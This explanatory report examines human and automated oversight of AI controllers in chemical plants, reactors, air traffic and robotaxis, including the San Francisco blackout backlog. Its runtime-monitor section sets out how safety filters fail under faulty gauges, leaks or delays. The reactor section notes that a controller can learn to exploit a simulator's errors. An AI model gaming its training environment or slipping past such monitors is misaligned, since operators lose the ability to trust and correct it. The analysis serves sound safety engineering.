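Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Because later rewards still count, the program can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. It tries many bad actions while learning, so engineers normally train it in a simulator.

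The program learns to maximise whatever the reward measures. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, calls the design of the reward the key to the method in an announcement by Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems. Suppose engineers want a steady liquid level and low steam use, and penalise the program by the square of the level error plus c times the steam used. It can keep the level within 2% using 10 tonnes of steam, or within 4% using 6 tonnes. If c is 1, the penalties are 14 and 22, so it keeps the level steadier. If c is 4, they are 44 and 40, so it saves steam and lets the level vary more. Both programs would have learned perfectly, but one of them might run the plant in a way the engineers find unacceptable.

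### The distillation column in Yokkaichi

Since 2022, Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning controller has run a distillation column at the ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. It gets part of its heat from other processes' waste heat, which varies, and the weather also affects it. The plant's conventional controllers could not compensate for these changes, so operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

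Distillation columns are hard to control partly because their inputs interact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020), an introduction to the subject, uses a column whose response depends strongly on how the inputs move in combination. As an invented example, suppose opening one valve by 1% raises the product's purity by 0.90 units and opening another by 1% lowers it by 0.85. Opening both by 1% raises purity by only 0.05, but opening the first and closing the second by 1% raises it by 1.75, 35 times as much. A controller that adjusts both valves at once has an advantage here over a person who adjusts them one at a time.

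Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials transferred control to an AI program in stages. The program first trained in a simulator of the plant. Yokogawa's Kenji Hasegawa writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the program needed about 30 learning trials. Engineers then tested it on past and live plant data. For the next six months, it only suggested valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted.

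The AI took direct control on 17 January 2022. It ran the column for 35 days, until the plant shut down for maintenance. No one took over manually during that time, and all the product met specification. The companies had set 30 days as the minimum for success. Over the following year, the AI kept working through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

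Fixed rules limit what the AI can do to the valves, and operators can switch it off. The plant's alarms and automatic trips work independently of the AI.

Operators found it hard to decide when to use that switch. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that several operators telephoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, and they could not tell whether an unusual move was clever or wrong. The column changed slowly enough for them to call, but a faster process might not have given them time. The team later described the model's reliability as 100%, and that much confidence could make operators slow to notice a real failure.

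The team also said it could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for this column meant adjusting two valves by hand every 15 minutes. After four years, some operators may have lost that skill, and newer ones may never have had it.

Evidence from outside the two companies covers how they set up the project but not how well it works. A 2021 description by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, published when the AI was still only advising operators, confirms that the engineers limited the AI's output to a safe range, tested it on a year of plant data and kept separate automatic shutdowns. *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, shows that the project was part of a government subsidy programme. Both documents rely on the companies' own accounts. The figures for steam and reliability come from Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials, and Yokogawa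 sponsored Control Global's coverage.

Yokogawa's accounts conflict on whether the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during maintenance. In 2023, the company said it had, and cited this as a sign of robustness. A later account describes a new version of the model that started in April 2022, after the maintenance. If engineers had to change the model, this case does not show that a learned controller can cope with a modified plant.

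Four years without a failure is also a small sample. If failures happen at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

P = e^(−λT)

If an AI controller fails at a constant rate of λ times a year, the probability of seeing no failures in T years falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T. Four years without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.75 failures a year, or one every 16 months.

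Yokogawa has since moved on to larger systems. In October 2025, it announced that several learned controllers, which engineers had introduced in three phases, were running the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and needed far fewer manual interventions, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of its standard plant control system that supports AI control, on sale from 19 November 2026. More plants may therefore adopt learned control before anyone has independently measured its failure rate.

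### Recognising an unfamiliar state

A controller that could detect states unlike those in its training data could stop before it made a mistake. FDMA describes another Japanese project, by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, in which the AI's output would go directly to the plant. The AI has to report an "unknown field" when the plant leaves the range covered by its training data. The developers also have to limit how often the AI wrongly classifies an unfamiliar state as familiar.

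The second requirement is harder, because every reading can be normal while the combination is new. A rising fuel level and a zero reading on the inflow meter are each common, but they should never occur together. A program that only checks each reading against its usual range would miss the problem. It could detect a stuck meter or a second source of fuel by checking whether the measured inflow explains the rise.

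The controller also has to detect unfamiliar conditions early enough to act on them. At the tank's faster flow, a warning with 60 cm left would leave too little time to close the valve. The controller would have to report the unfamiliar flow as soon as it began, with well over 120 cm left, and start closing the valve without waiting for anyone.

Road vehicle engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. The vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 emphasises detecting when a system has left this domain and then falling back to safe behaviour, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in power grids, vehicles, computing and communications. In all four fields, the survey found no adequate safety guarantees for changed conditions and little monitoring of agents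 while they run.

Training on more failures would help, but failures are rare. One company in METI's casebook points out that some equipment has a fault at most about once a year, so collecting enough examples would take a long time. Engineers can simulate the missing examples, but they then have to trust the simulator to reproduce faults accurately.

### What a simulated reactor can show

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model (360 million parameters) to control the power of a simulated nuclear reactor. The model first learned what valid commands for the control rods look like, then which commands produce a desired change in power. In each test, the model wrote a command, the simulator carried it out, and the researchers checked how close the power came to the target.

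Increasing the number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 raised the share of runs that ended within 1% of the target power from 6% to 92%. It also made the results about 500 times less variable and eliminated misses of more than 10%. The training examples covered four types of rod movement evenly, but the trained model moved a single group of rods in 95% of runs, though nobody had rewarded it for this. The tendency was useful because moving one group was apparently more reliable, but engineers discovered it only by running the model.

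Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 tests for each size of training set. If no test missed by more than 10%, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, or about one in 667, by the same reasoning as for the distillation column. NRC staff assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands. Showing that a controller is that reliable would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

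Simulation makes it practical to run 30,000 tests, but they all share the simulator's omissions. If the simulator doesn't model sticking rods, for example, the tests can't show how the controller handles one. A real reactor also has sensors that drift and parts that wear, and a controller can learn to exploit a simulator's errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their tests covered a single command under normal conditions, without sensor faults. They propose the model as one component of a larger safety system.

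They also adapted the controller to a second simulator, where it succeeded more than 94% of the time. The adaptation included further training, so the result suggests the method works for more than one reactor. It does not show that a finished controller could be used safely on a reactor it had not been trained on.

Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a real reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first in the United States. A conventional controller can do this without AI, so unless a learned controller chose the adjustments, the test is evidence only about remote automation.

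### Air traffic agents in a trainee's examination

Air traffic control already has examinations that people must pass before they can work alone. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapted the ones from the five-month basic course at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, to test AI agents. The agents could practise on about 30 exercises but, like trainees, had not seen the three half-hour examination exercises before. Instructors watched each run and wrote a report, and a certified assessor then judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

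Hawk follows rules its developers drew from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet a set of constraints. Neither agent uses machine learning. The examination left out radio communication and attitude to training, which trainees also have to pass.

| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
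| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Hawk's readable rules made it easier to improve. The assessor had criticised its short-term planning, so the developers changed its logic to find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. With a learned controller, they might have had to change the reward or the training examples and then check that nothing else had become worse.

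Hawk failed on safety even though it never let two aircraft get too close. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six occasions when Hawk did not ensure separation. Controllers ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if they give no more.

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, 45 nautical miles apart and closing at 16 miles a minute. In two and a half minutes they will be less than the required 5 miles apart. An agent may plan to turn one of them after a minute, which would be safe if the agent kept working. If it failed just before the turn, a person would have a minute and a half to notice, understand the traffic and act. If the agent had already put the aircraft 1,000 feet apart in height, the person would not need to act quickly to keep them apart. The trainee's standard therefore tests how much time an agent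 would leave a person to take over, which a count of near misses does not measure.

The instructors seem to have judged agents about as consistently as they judged trainees. At least seven instructors independently scored 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was well above chance, and it was no lower for the agents' runs. The method could therefore test a learned agent too, though a pass would only show that the agent had reached the level of someone early in their training.

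### A simple monitor around a complex controller

Runtime assurance protects a process without requiring anyone to understand the complex controller. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground, does this with a human pilot in the controller's place. For an AI system that chooses the flow into the fuel tank, engineers would design four parts:

1. The safe limit is the level of the overflow.
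2. The monitor is a gauge and a short program, separate from the AI, that calculate how much space is left and how fast the fuel is rising.
3. The backup controller closes the valve and does nothing else.
4. The switching rule gives control to the backup when the space left is only just enough for the valve to close. This is 12 cm at the slower flow and 120 cm at the faster one, plus a safety margin.

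Engineers also have to decide when the AI may resume control. If it resumed as soon as the fuel stopped rising, control might switch back and forth near the limit. It would be safer to wait until an operator has found the cause.

The Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s, let engineers try new control software on a running system while keeping a simpler controller in reserve. Shielding, a related method, stops reinforcement-learning programs from taking unsafe actions. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) cites both and applies a similar gate to an AI agent that supervises a distillation process.

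A gentler design corrects the AI's action without replacing the AI. Let L be the fuel level, Lmax the level of the overflow, and q the speed at which the AI wants the level to rise. A filter permits

q ≤ α·(Lmax − L)

where α sets how strict the filter is. With 60 cm left and α at 0.05 per minute, the level may rise by at most 3 cm a minute. If the AI asks for 4, the filter reduces this to 3. With 30 cm left, the limit is 1.5.

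To see why the tank cannot overflow, let h be the space left, Lmax − L. It shrinks at the speed q, so the rule means that

h′ ≥ −α·h, and therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

The right-hand side keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Even if the AI always takes the maximum, 22 cm are left after 20 minutes and 3 cm after an hour. The proof does not depend on how the AI chooses q, so it also holds in states unlike those in the AI's training.

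This protection makes the last part of the tank take much longer to fill, because at the slower flow the filter begins to reduce the inflow with 80 cm left. With a larger α, the filter would interfere less but leave less room for error.

### How the guarantee fails

The proof depends on three assumptions: the gauge is right, the valve responds at once, and fuel enters only through that valve. The following table shows what happens when one of them is wrong. The tank starts with 60 cm left, and the AI always takes as much as the filter allows, up to 4 cm a minute.

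| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Never overflows |
| The gauge reads 10 cm too low | Overflows after 39 minutes |
| The gauge sticks with 60 cm showing | Overflows after 20 minutes |
| A leaking second valve adds 1 cm a minute | Overflows after 28 minutes |
| The valve responds 3 minutes late, and α is 0.5 | Overflows after 15 minutes |

Gauge error is the simplest to correct. If engineers know the gauge is never wrong by more than 10 cm, they can set Lmax 10 cm below the real overflow level. This margin does not help with a stuck gauge, whose error keeps growing, so they also need a second gauge that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

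In the leaking valve example, the filter's model is wrong because it omits the leak. The filter limits the modeled flow to 3 cm a minute, but the level rises by 4 cm a minute. As the tank fills, the filter closes the main valve almost completely, but the leak continues. The monitor could detect the leak by comparing the measured inflow with the rise in the level, but stopping it requires a valve that can shut off both sources.

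Delay turns the filter into the same equation as the overheated vessel, with α in place of K:

h′(t) = −α·h(t − τ)

The space left stays above zero if ατ is no more than 1/e, or about 0.37. With α at 0.05 per minute, the filter can tolerate a delay of about 7 minutes, which is enough for a valve that responds 3 minutes late. With α at 0.5 per minute, it can tolerate only 44 seconds. At that setting, the filter doesn't start reducing the flow until 8 cm of space is left, and another 12 cm of fuel would enter before the valve responded.

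Even with a perfect gauge and model, the guarantee applies only if the filter starts working while the backup still has time to succeed. With 60 cm left at the faster flow, the filter would require an immediate cut from 40 cm a minute to 3, but the tank would overflow before the valve could close.

An overflow is also an unusually clear limit. On a power grid with many AI controllers, the monitors could cause another collapse like the Iberian blackout if they all switched to backups at once, so engineers would have to test the monitors together.

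### When a plant can stop asking for approval

The best place to start is the period when people still approve the AI's actions. If the AI in Yokkaichi had suggested a setting every 15 minutes for six months, operators would have reviewed about 17,500 suggestions. Suppose they rejected 200, and engineers later found that 10 of these would have caused harm. The engineers could then check whether the fixed limits and automatic trips would have stopped all 10. If three would have got through, the plant still needed the operators' protection. If the limits and trips would have stopped all 10, the operators' review added no safety in those cases and prevented 190 useful adjustments.

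Operators may also have approved harmful suggestions, particularly if they trusted the AI. Engineers can measure this by inserting a few wrong suggestions during simulator exercises. If operators catch only one in three, their approval is much weaker protection than it appears. That would be a reason to improve the monitor, because removing approval without replacing it would let through even the wrong suggestions that operators now catch.

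Few rare faults will occur in six months, so engineers need to create them. They can give the AI a stuck gauge, late readings, a leaking valve or an unfamiliar flow, first in the simulator and then, where it is safe, on the real plant. Each test should show that the monitor, using the actual valve, acts in time. People outside the vendor and the plant should choose some of the tests and keep them secret until the day of the test, as NATS does with its examinations.

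A monitor also reduces how much operating experience the AI needs. If the AI runs for four years without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most 0.75 times a year on average. If an independent monitor misses one failure in 100, the two together let through at most 0.0075 failures a year, or one in about 130 years. Showing the same rate for the AI alone would take about 400 years of operation without a failure. The calculation assumes that the AI and the monitor fail independently, but if they share a gauge, a fault in it can make both fail. It also assumes that the AI stays the same, so a new version should go back to advising operators until it has built up its own record.

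This evidence would justify letting the AI act without human approval only in conditions that the tests covered and where the backup leads to a safe state. For a slow distillation column with well-tested trips, that could include most of normal operation. The AI should need approval again for a restart after maintenance or a new mixture of raw materials, until engineers have tested it in that situation. Al-Refai and colleagues propose a similar principle for AI agents in general, with grades of certification like those in aviation.

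When a process moves too fast for a person to approve each action, removing the approval step loses nothing, but the AI still has to do better than a fixed automatic response. That comparison has to include the harm done when the AI is wrong. A learned controller may usually find a gentler way to avoid an overflow than a simple shut-off does, but it is still worse if it occasionally leaves the valve open.

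Finally, managers have to show that the plant can cope when the AI stops. They could switch the AI off without warning on an ordinary shift, with the trips still active, and time how long operators take to stabilise the column by hand. If operators cannot do it in time, they need regular practice or the plant needs a backup that shuts the column down automatically.

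## Can a few people supervise many machines?

Operators who take over a distillation column have only that column to stabilise, while the people who support driverless cars may get requests from hundreds of vehicles within a few minutes. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these people on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Whether that is enough depends largely on how many cars need help at once.

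### What a remote assistant does

In remote assistance, people at a distance respond to requests from automated vehicles without driving them. They might confirm that a traffic light is out or provide a route around an obstacle. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they do this: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

All seven replied that the vehicle's own software normally does the driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that its staff can only advise, and that a lorry follows their advice only if it can do so safely. At Motional, the car typically stops and sends a proposed plan, which the agent approves or replaces. Tesla allows the most human control, letting staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph,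 but it told Markey that nobody has used the tool outside training.

Waymo's agents answer requests from the cars and do not watch the cars between requests. A free agent with the right training answers each request and is then free to take another. Meanwhile, the car's software keeps working on the question and usually resolves it before the agent replies. Agents therefore don't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, or take over within seconds as a driver might. But they haven't seen what led up to each request.

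Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's time to look and respond. The network adds little to this, with a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for the roughly half who are in the Philippines.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats network delay as a serious risk. Among the companies that gave figures, average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has found a limit for remote assistance. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters to someone steering it. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when the car is standing at a junction, and the wait for a free agent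 can be much longer.

### How many cars one person can support

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can handle:

machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person spends on each request for help. If a car can drive for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can supervise ten cars, because they can help the other nine while the first one drives.

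Based on Waymo's figures, there are about 43 cars per agent. For agents to keep up, each car must run for about 42 minutes between requests if a request takes a minute, or about 7 minutes if it takes 10 seconds. These figures are rough because some cars are off the road at any time and some agents specialise in collisions and other emergencies.

The formula also assumes that each request arrives just as the agent finishes the last one. Real requests arrive irregularly, so some have to wait. If answers take a minute on average and an agent working alone is busy 90% of the time, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of 9 minutes. With a shared pool of 70 equally busy agents, the average wait is about 3 seconds, because one of them will nearly always be free soon. Waymo's pool is therefore efficient, and answers within seconds are plausible on an ordinary day. But the calculation assumes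 that cars need help for unrelated reasons.

### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation first and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced this precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars stood still in the road.

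The following times come from Waymo's filing (2026) with the California Public Utilities Commission and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals fail, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
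| About 15:00 | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of its cars |
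| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about the cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the problem at dark signals. It also does not show how long a typical stop lasted.

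SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes many more went unrecorded because staff had more urgent work. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of the incidents, once delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also had a backlog, so dispatchers had trouble reaching anyone who could move a car. They called the line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on it in total, probably mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

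Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. By Waymo's own times, the company took 55 minutes to suspend the service after requests surged, which supports his view. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that sorting and assigning requests poorly could make delays grow much faster than a shortage of agents alone would. He also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car at the back might still be unable to move after getting its answer.

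Smith was speculating, but Waymo later introduced a form of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the state commission's staff asked the company in May about its procedures for major disruptions, and approved an expansion of its service in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the San Francisco outage. The staff answered that road safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. They considered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements, so their approval is not a finding that the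 backlog could not happen again.

Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco again over the Fourth of July weekend. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* attributes this to dead batteries. Agents cannot recharge a battery remotely, so the changes Waymo made after the blackout would have done little to help.

### When every car needs help at once

A backlog can grow quickly when many cars need help at once. Suppose a blackout affects 1,000 cars, and 70 agents are on duty. Each car drives for 3 minutes, reaches a dark traffic signal and requests confirmation, which takes an agent 1 minute to answer. The fan-out formula gives four cars per agent, so the agents can support only 280 cars without delay.

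Together, the agents clear 70 requests a minute, so they need about 14.3 minutes to answer every car once. Each car spends 3 of those minutes driving, so it stands still for about 11 minutes at each request. At any moment, about 210 cars are moving and 790 are standing. The queue reaches nearly its full length within about 10 minutes. The example leaves out the extra delay caused when cars block one another.

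The daily average would hide all this. Suppose the blackout lasts an hour and each car makes one request an hour for the rest of the day. If every answer came promptly, the cars would send 38,000 requests that day, and 70 agents can answer 100,800. On average, 70 agents seem to be more than twice as many as necessary, but during the blackout the cars need 3.6 times that number.

A margin for ordinary variation would not be enough either, because the blackout affects every car at once and would require 250 agents. If cars need help independently and send an average of 60 requests a minute, more than 85 arrive in only about one minute in a thousand, so a manager who planned from such data might consider 85 agents ample.

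At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the company analyses demand for assistance in detail and can increase staffing to match, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). This should work when demand follows a familiar pattern, as on a busy Friday evening. But a forecast based on ordinary days will not predict a blackout, and the queue may already be long by the time the company responds.

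### A wrong answer about a school bus

A quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which had not yet determined the probable cause.

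All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it does disprove the broadest version of the claim. A narrower version may still hold, because a car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But a car is least able to reject advice about things its software is unsure of, which is where it needs advice. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact that the software was unsure of, and no obstacle contradicted it.

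Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. The agent was in Michigan, so distance probably wasn't the cause. The bus kept its stop arms out until after the car had passed, so even an image several seconds old should have shown them. The agent more likely misread the scene or the question, though only the investigation can establish this.

Software had caused similar violations without wrong advice from an agent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. Waymo reported that recall a month before the Austin incident. Having the software ask an agent for confirmation is a reasonable safeguard against such an error, but it helps only if the agent is right more often than the software would be.

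The car could require a second agent to agree before passing a possible school bus. This helps much less if both agents misread the same poor image. The second check also doubles the work, so companies should probably reserve it for moves that could seriously hurt someone.

### Fewer requests, more agents or better places to stop

The invented blackout gives a way to compare the remedies.

| Change | How long a car stands at each request | Main drawback |
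|---|---|---|
| None | 11 minutes | Cars block the road |
| Cars drive for 15 minutes between requests instead of 3 | Just over 1 minute | The software has to be right more often without help |
| One answer serves five cars | Just over 1 minute | One mistake misleads five cars |
| 70 reserve agents join the first 70 | 4 minutes | They are idle on most days and may arrive too late |
| Cars wait out of traffic | 11 minutes, but off the road | There may not be enough space |

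When a problem is known, the most attractive remedy is to reduce how often the machines request help. At Motional, unusual fixed obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, after improvements in how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. But other problems can create new work for human agents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes changes that let Waymo's agents help more when a car enters a freeway construction zone.

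A car that requests less help may also make more mistakes. During the San Francisco blackout, police directed traffic at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo filed a recall in November 2026 to improve how its cars handle junctions with manual traffic control. The cars may still need help from an agent at those junctions.

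Grouped answers work for facts that many cars share. An agent could confirm once that the signals at a junction are out, and every approaching car could use that answer for the next few minutes. But a shared answer can't establish whether a particular car has room to cross.

Reserve agents help with problems that nobody predicted, but in the example they would have to start within about 10 minutes to prevent most of the queue. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and can add agents, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. In the example, 70 agents could support the fleet without delay if the company took 720 cars off the road, but those cars would need somewhere to go.

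An agent has time to respond if the car can stop somewhere without causing harm, just as safe states give supervisors time in other processes. Smith argues that a car is not in a safe state if it has stopped in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds somewhere to pull over. In December, however, cars that were waiting for an agent stayed at the junctions. Waymo could set a time limit after which the car treats a missing answer as a lost connection and moves out of the way. Aurora already requires its lorries to remain safe if an agent fails to respond, whatever the reason, for example by pulling off the freeway.

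This remedy should come first because it is the only one that doesn't require knowing the cause or reaching an agent. The San Francisco outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and agents can't help a car that has no connection, however many there are. But hundreds of cars may not find enough kerb space, and after an earthquake even parked cars could obstruct an evacuation. Companies would need to agree with the city in advance on where cars can park, and still reduce requests to agents so that fewer cars have to park there.

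### The figures that would show what ratio is safe

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. Waymo also withheld its detailed ratios of agents to vehicles and its incident logs, saying competitors could use them. San Francisco cannot see how long the December stops lasted or where they happened, because Waymo claimed confidentiality for the detailed data it gives the state. Markey's office recommends that policymakers make sure remote assistance meets clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further, but it does not propose any benchmarks.

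A small change to the fan-out formula would provide one:

cars per agent = (neglect time + longest acceptable stop) / interaction time

In a hypothetical blackout, cars drive for 3 minutes between requests for help, and each request takes an agent 1 minute. If each stop can last at most 2 minutes, one agent can supervise (3 + 2)/1, or five, cars. At 43 cars per agent, each stop would last 40 minutes if the blackout affected the whole fleet. The same ratio would be harmless if cars drove for an hour between requests, so a regulator cannot set one ratio for every company.

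The most useful figure would be the neglect time in the worst hour of a real disruption, which for Waymo could be the hour after 5 pm on 20 December. Companies should also publish how long agents take per request, and how long cars stand still in the slowest 1% of cases. The locations of the stops matter too, since a ten-minute stop that is harmless in a parking bay can do harm in front of a fire station. To measure how often agents give wrong advice, companies could mix test questions with known answers in with the real ones, and check in simulation how often the cars' software rejects the mistakes.

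Records of past disruptions will not cover new kinds. Koopman told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should require some proof that companies could handle an earthquake. A company could simulate requests from every car in a city at once, send them to the agents actually on duty, and cut some of the connections. It would pass if no simulated car blocked a road for longer than the limit. The company would have to repeat the test as its fleet grew. Waymo's freeway recall in November 2026 covered more than 4,400 cars, or about 63 per agent if the company still had only 70 agents on duty.

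## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

The remote agent in Austin is easy to blame for answering "No" to the question about the school bus, but other people worded the question, decided what the agent would see and judged that one answer was enough. Some people think naming a supervisor keeps a human responsible when a machine does most of the work. Others think the supervisor ends up taking the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

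*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* takes the first position. It compares AI to a co-pilot that can monitor the flight and take over tasks, while the human pilot makes the critical decisions and has ultimate responsibility. The article accepts that human oversight does not always improve results, because machines are more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses. It argues that a clear hierarchy shows who is accountable and who has to weigh the evidence.

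In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) set a stricter condition called meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. People must understand what the system is doing and be able to intervene, and responsibility must be traceable to them. Liu and Xu cite a definition under which people also need adequate time to make an informed choice. By that definition, nobody has meaningful control of the fuel tank at the faster flow.

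### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is often the person closest to the accident but has only limited control over what happens. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and the 2009 Air France crash in the Atlantic, in which ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft.

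In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they expected people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do poorly. He argues that these policies can legitimise a faulty algorithm, because an agency can point to the human supervisor as a safeguard. They also shift accountability from the agency and the vendor to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

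Green was writing about government decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, for which an official may have minutes or hours. His doubts about human ability apply more strongly when people have only seconds. His point about legitimacy applies to some plants more than others. If independent trips protect a process, the supervisor is one safeguard among several, and the company cannot easily use the supervisor's presence to excuse a bad controller.

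### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 metres a second), with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
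|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering can no longer avoid her, and a programmed one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car begins to slow and an alert sounds |
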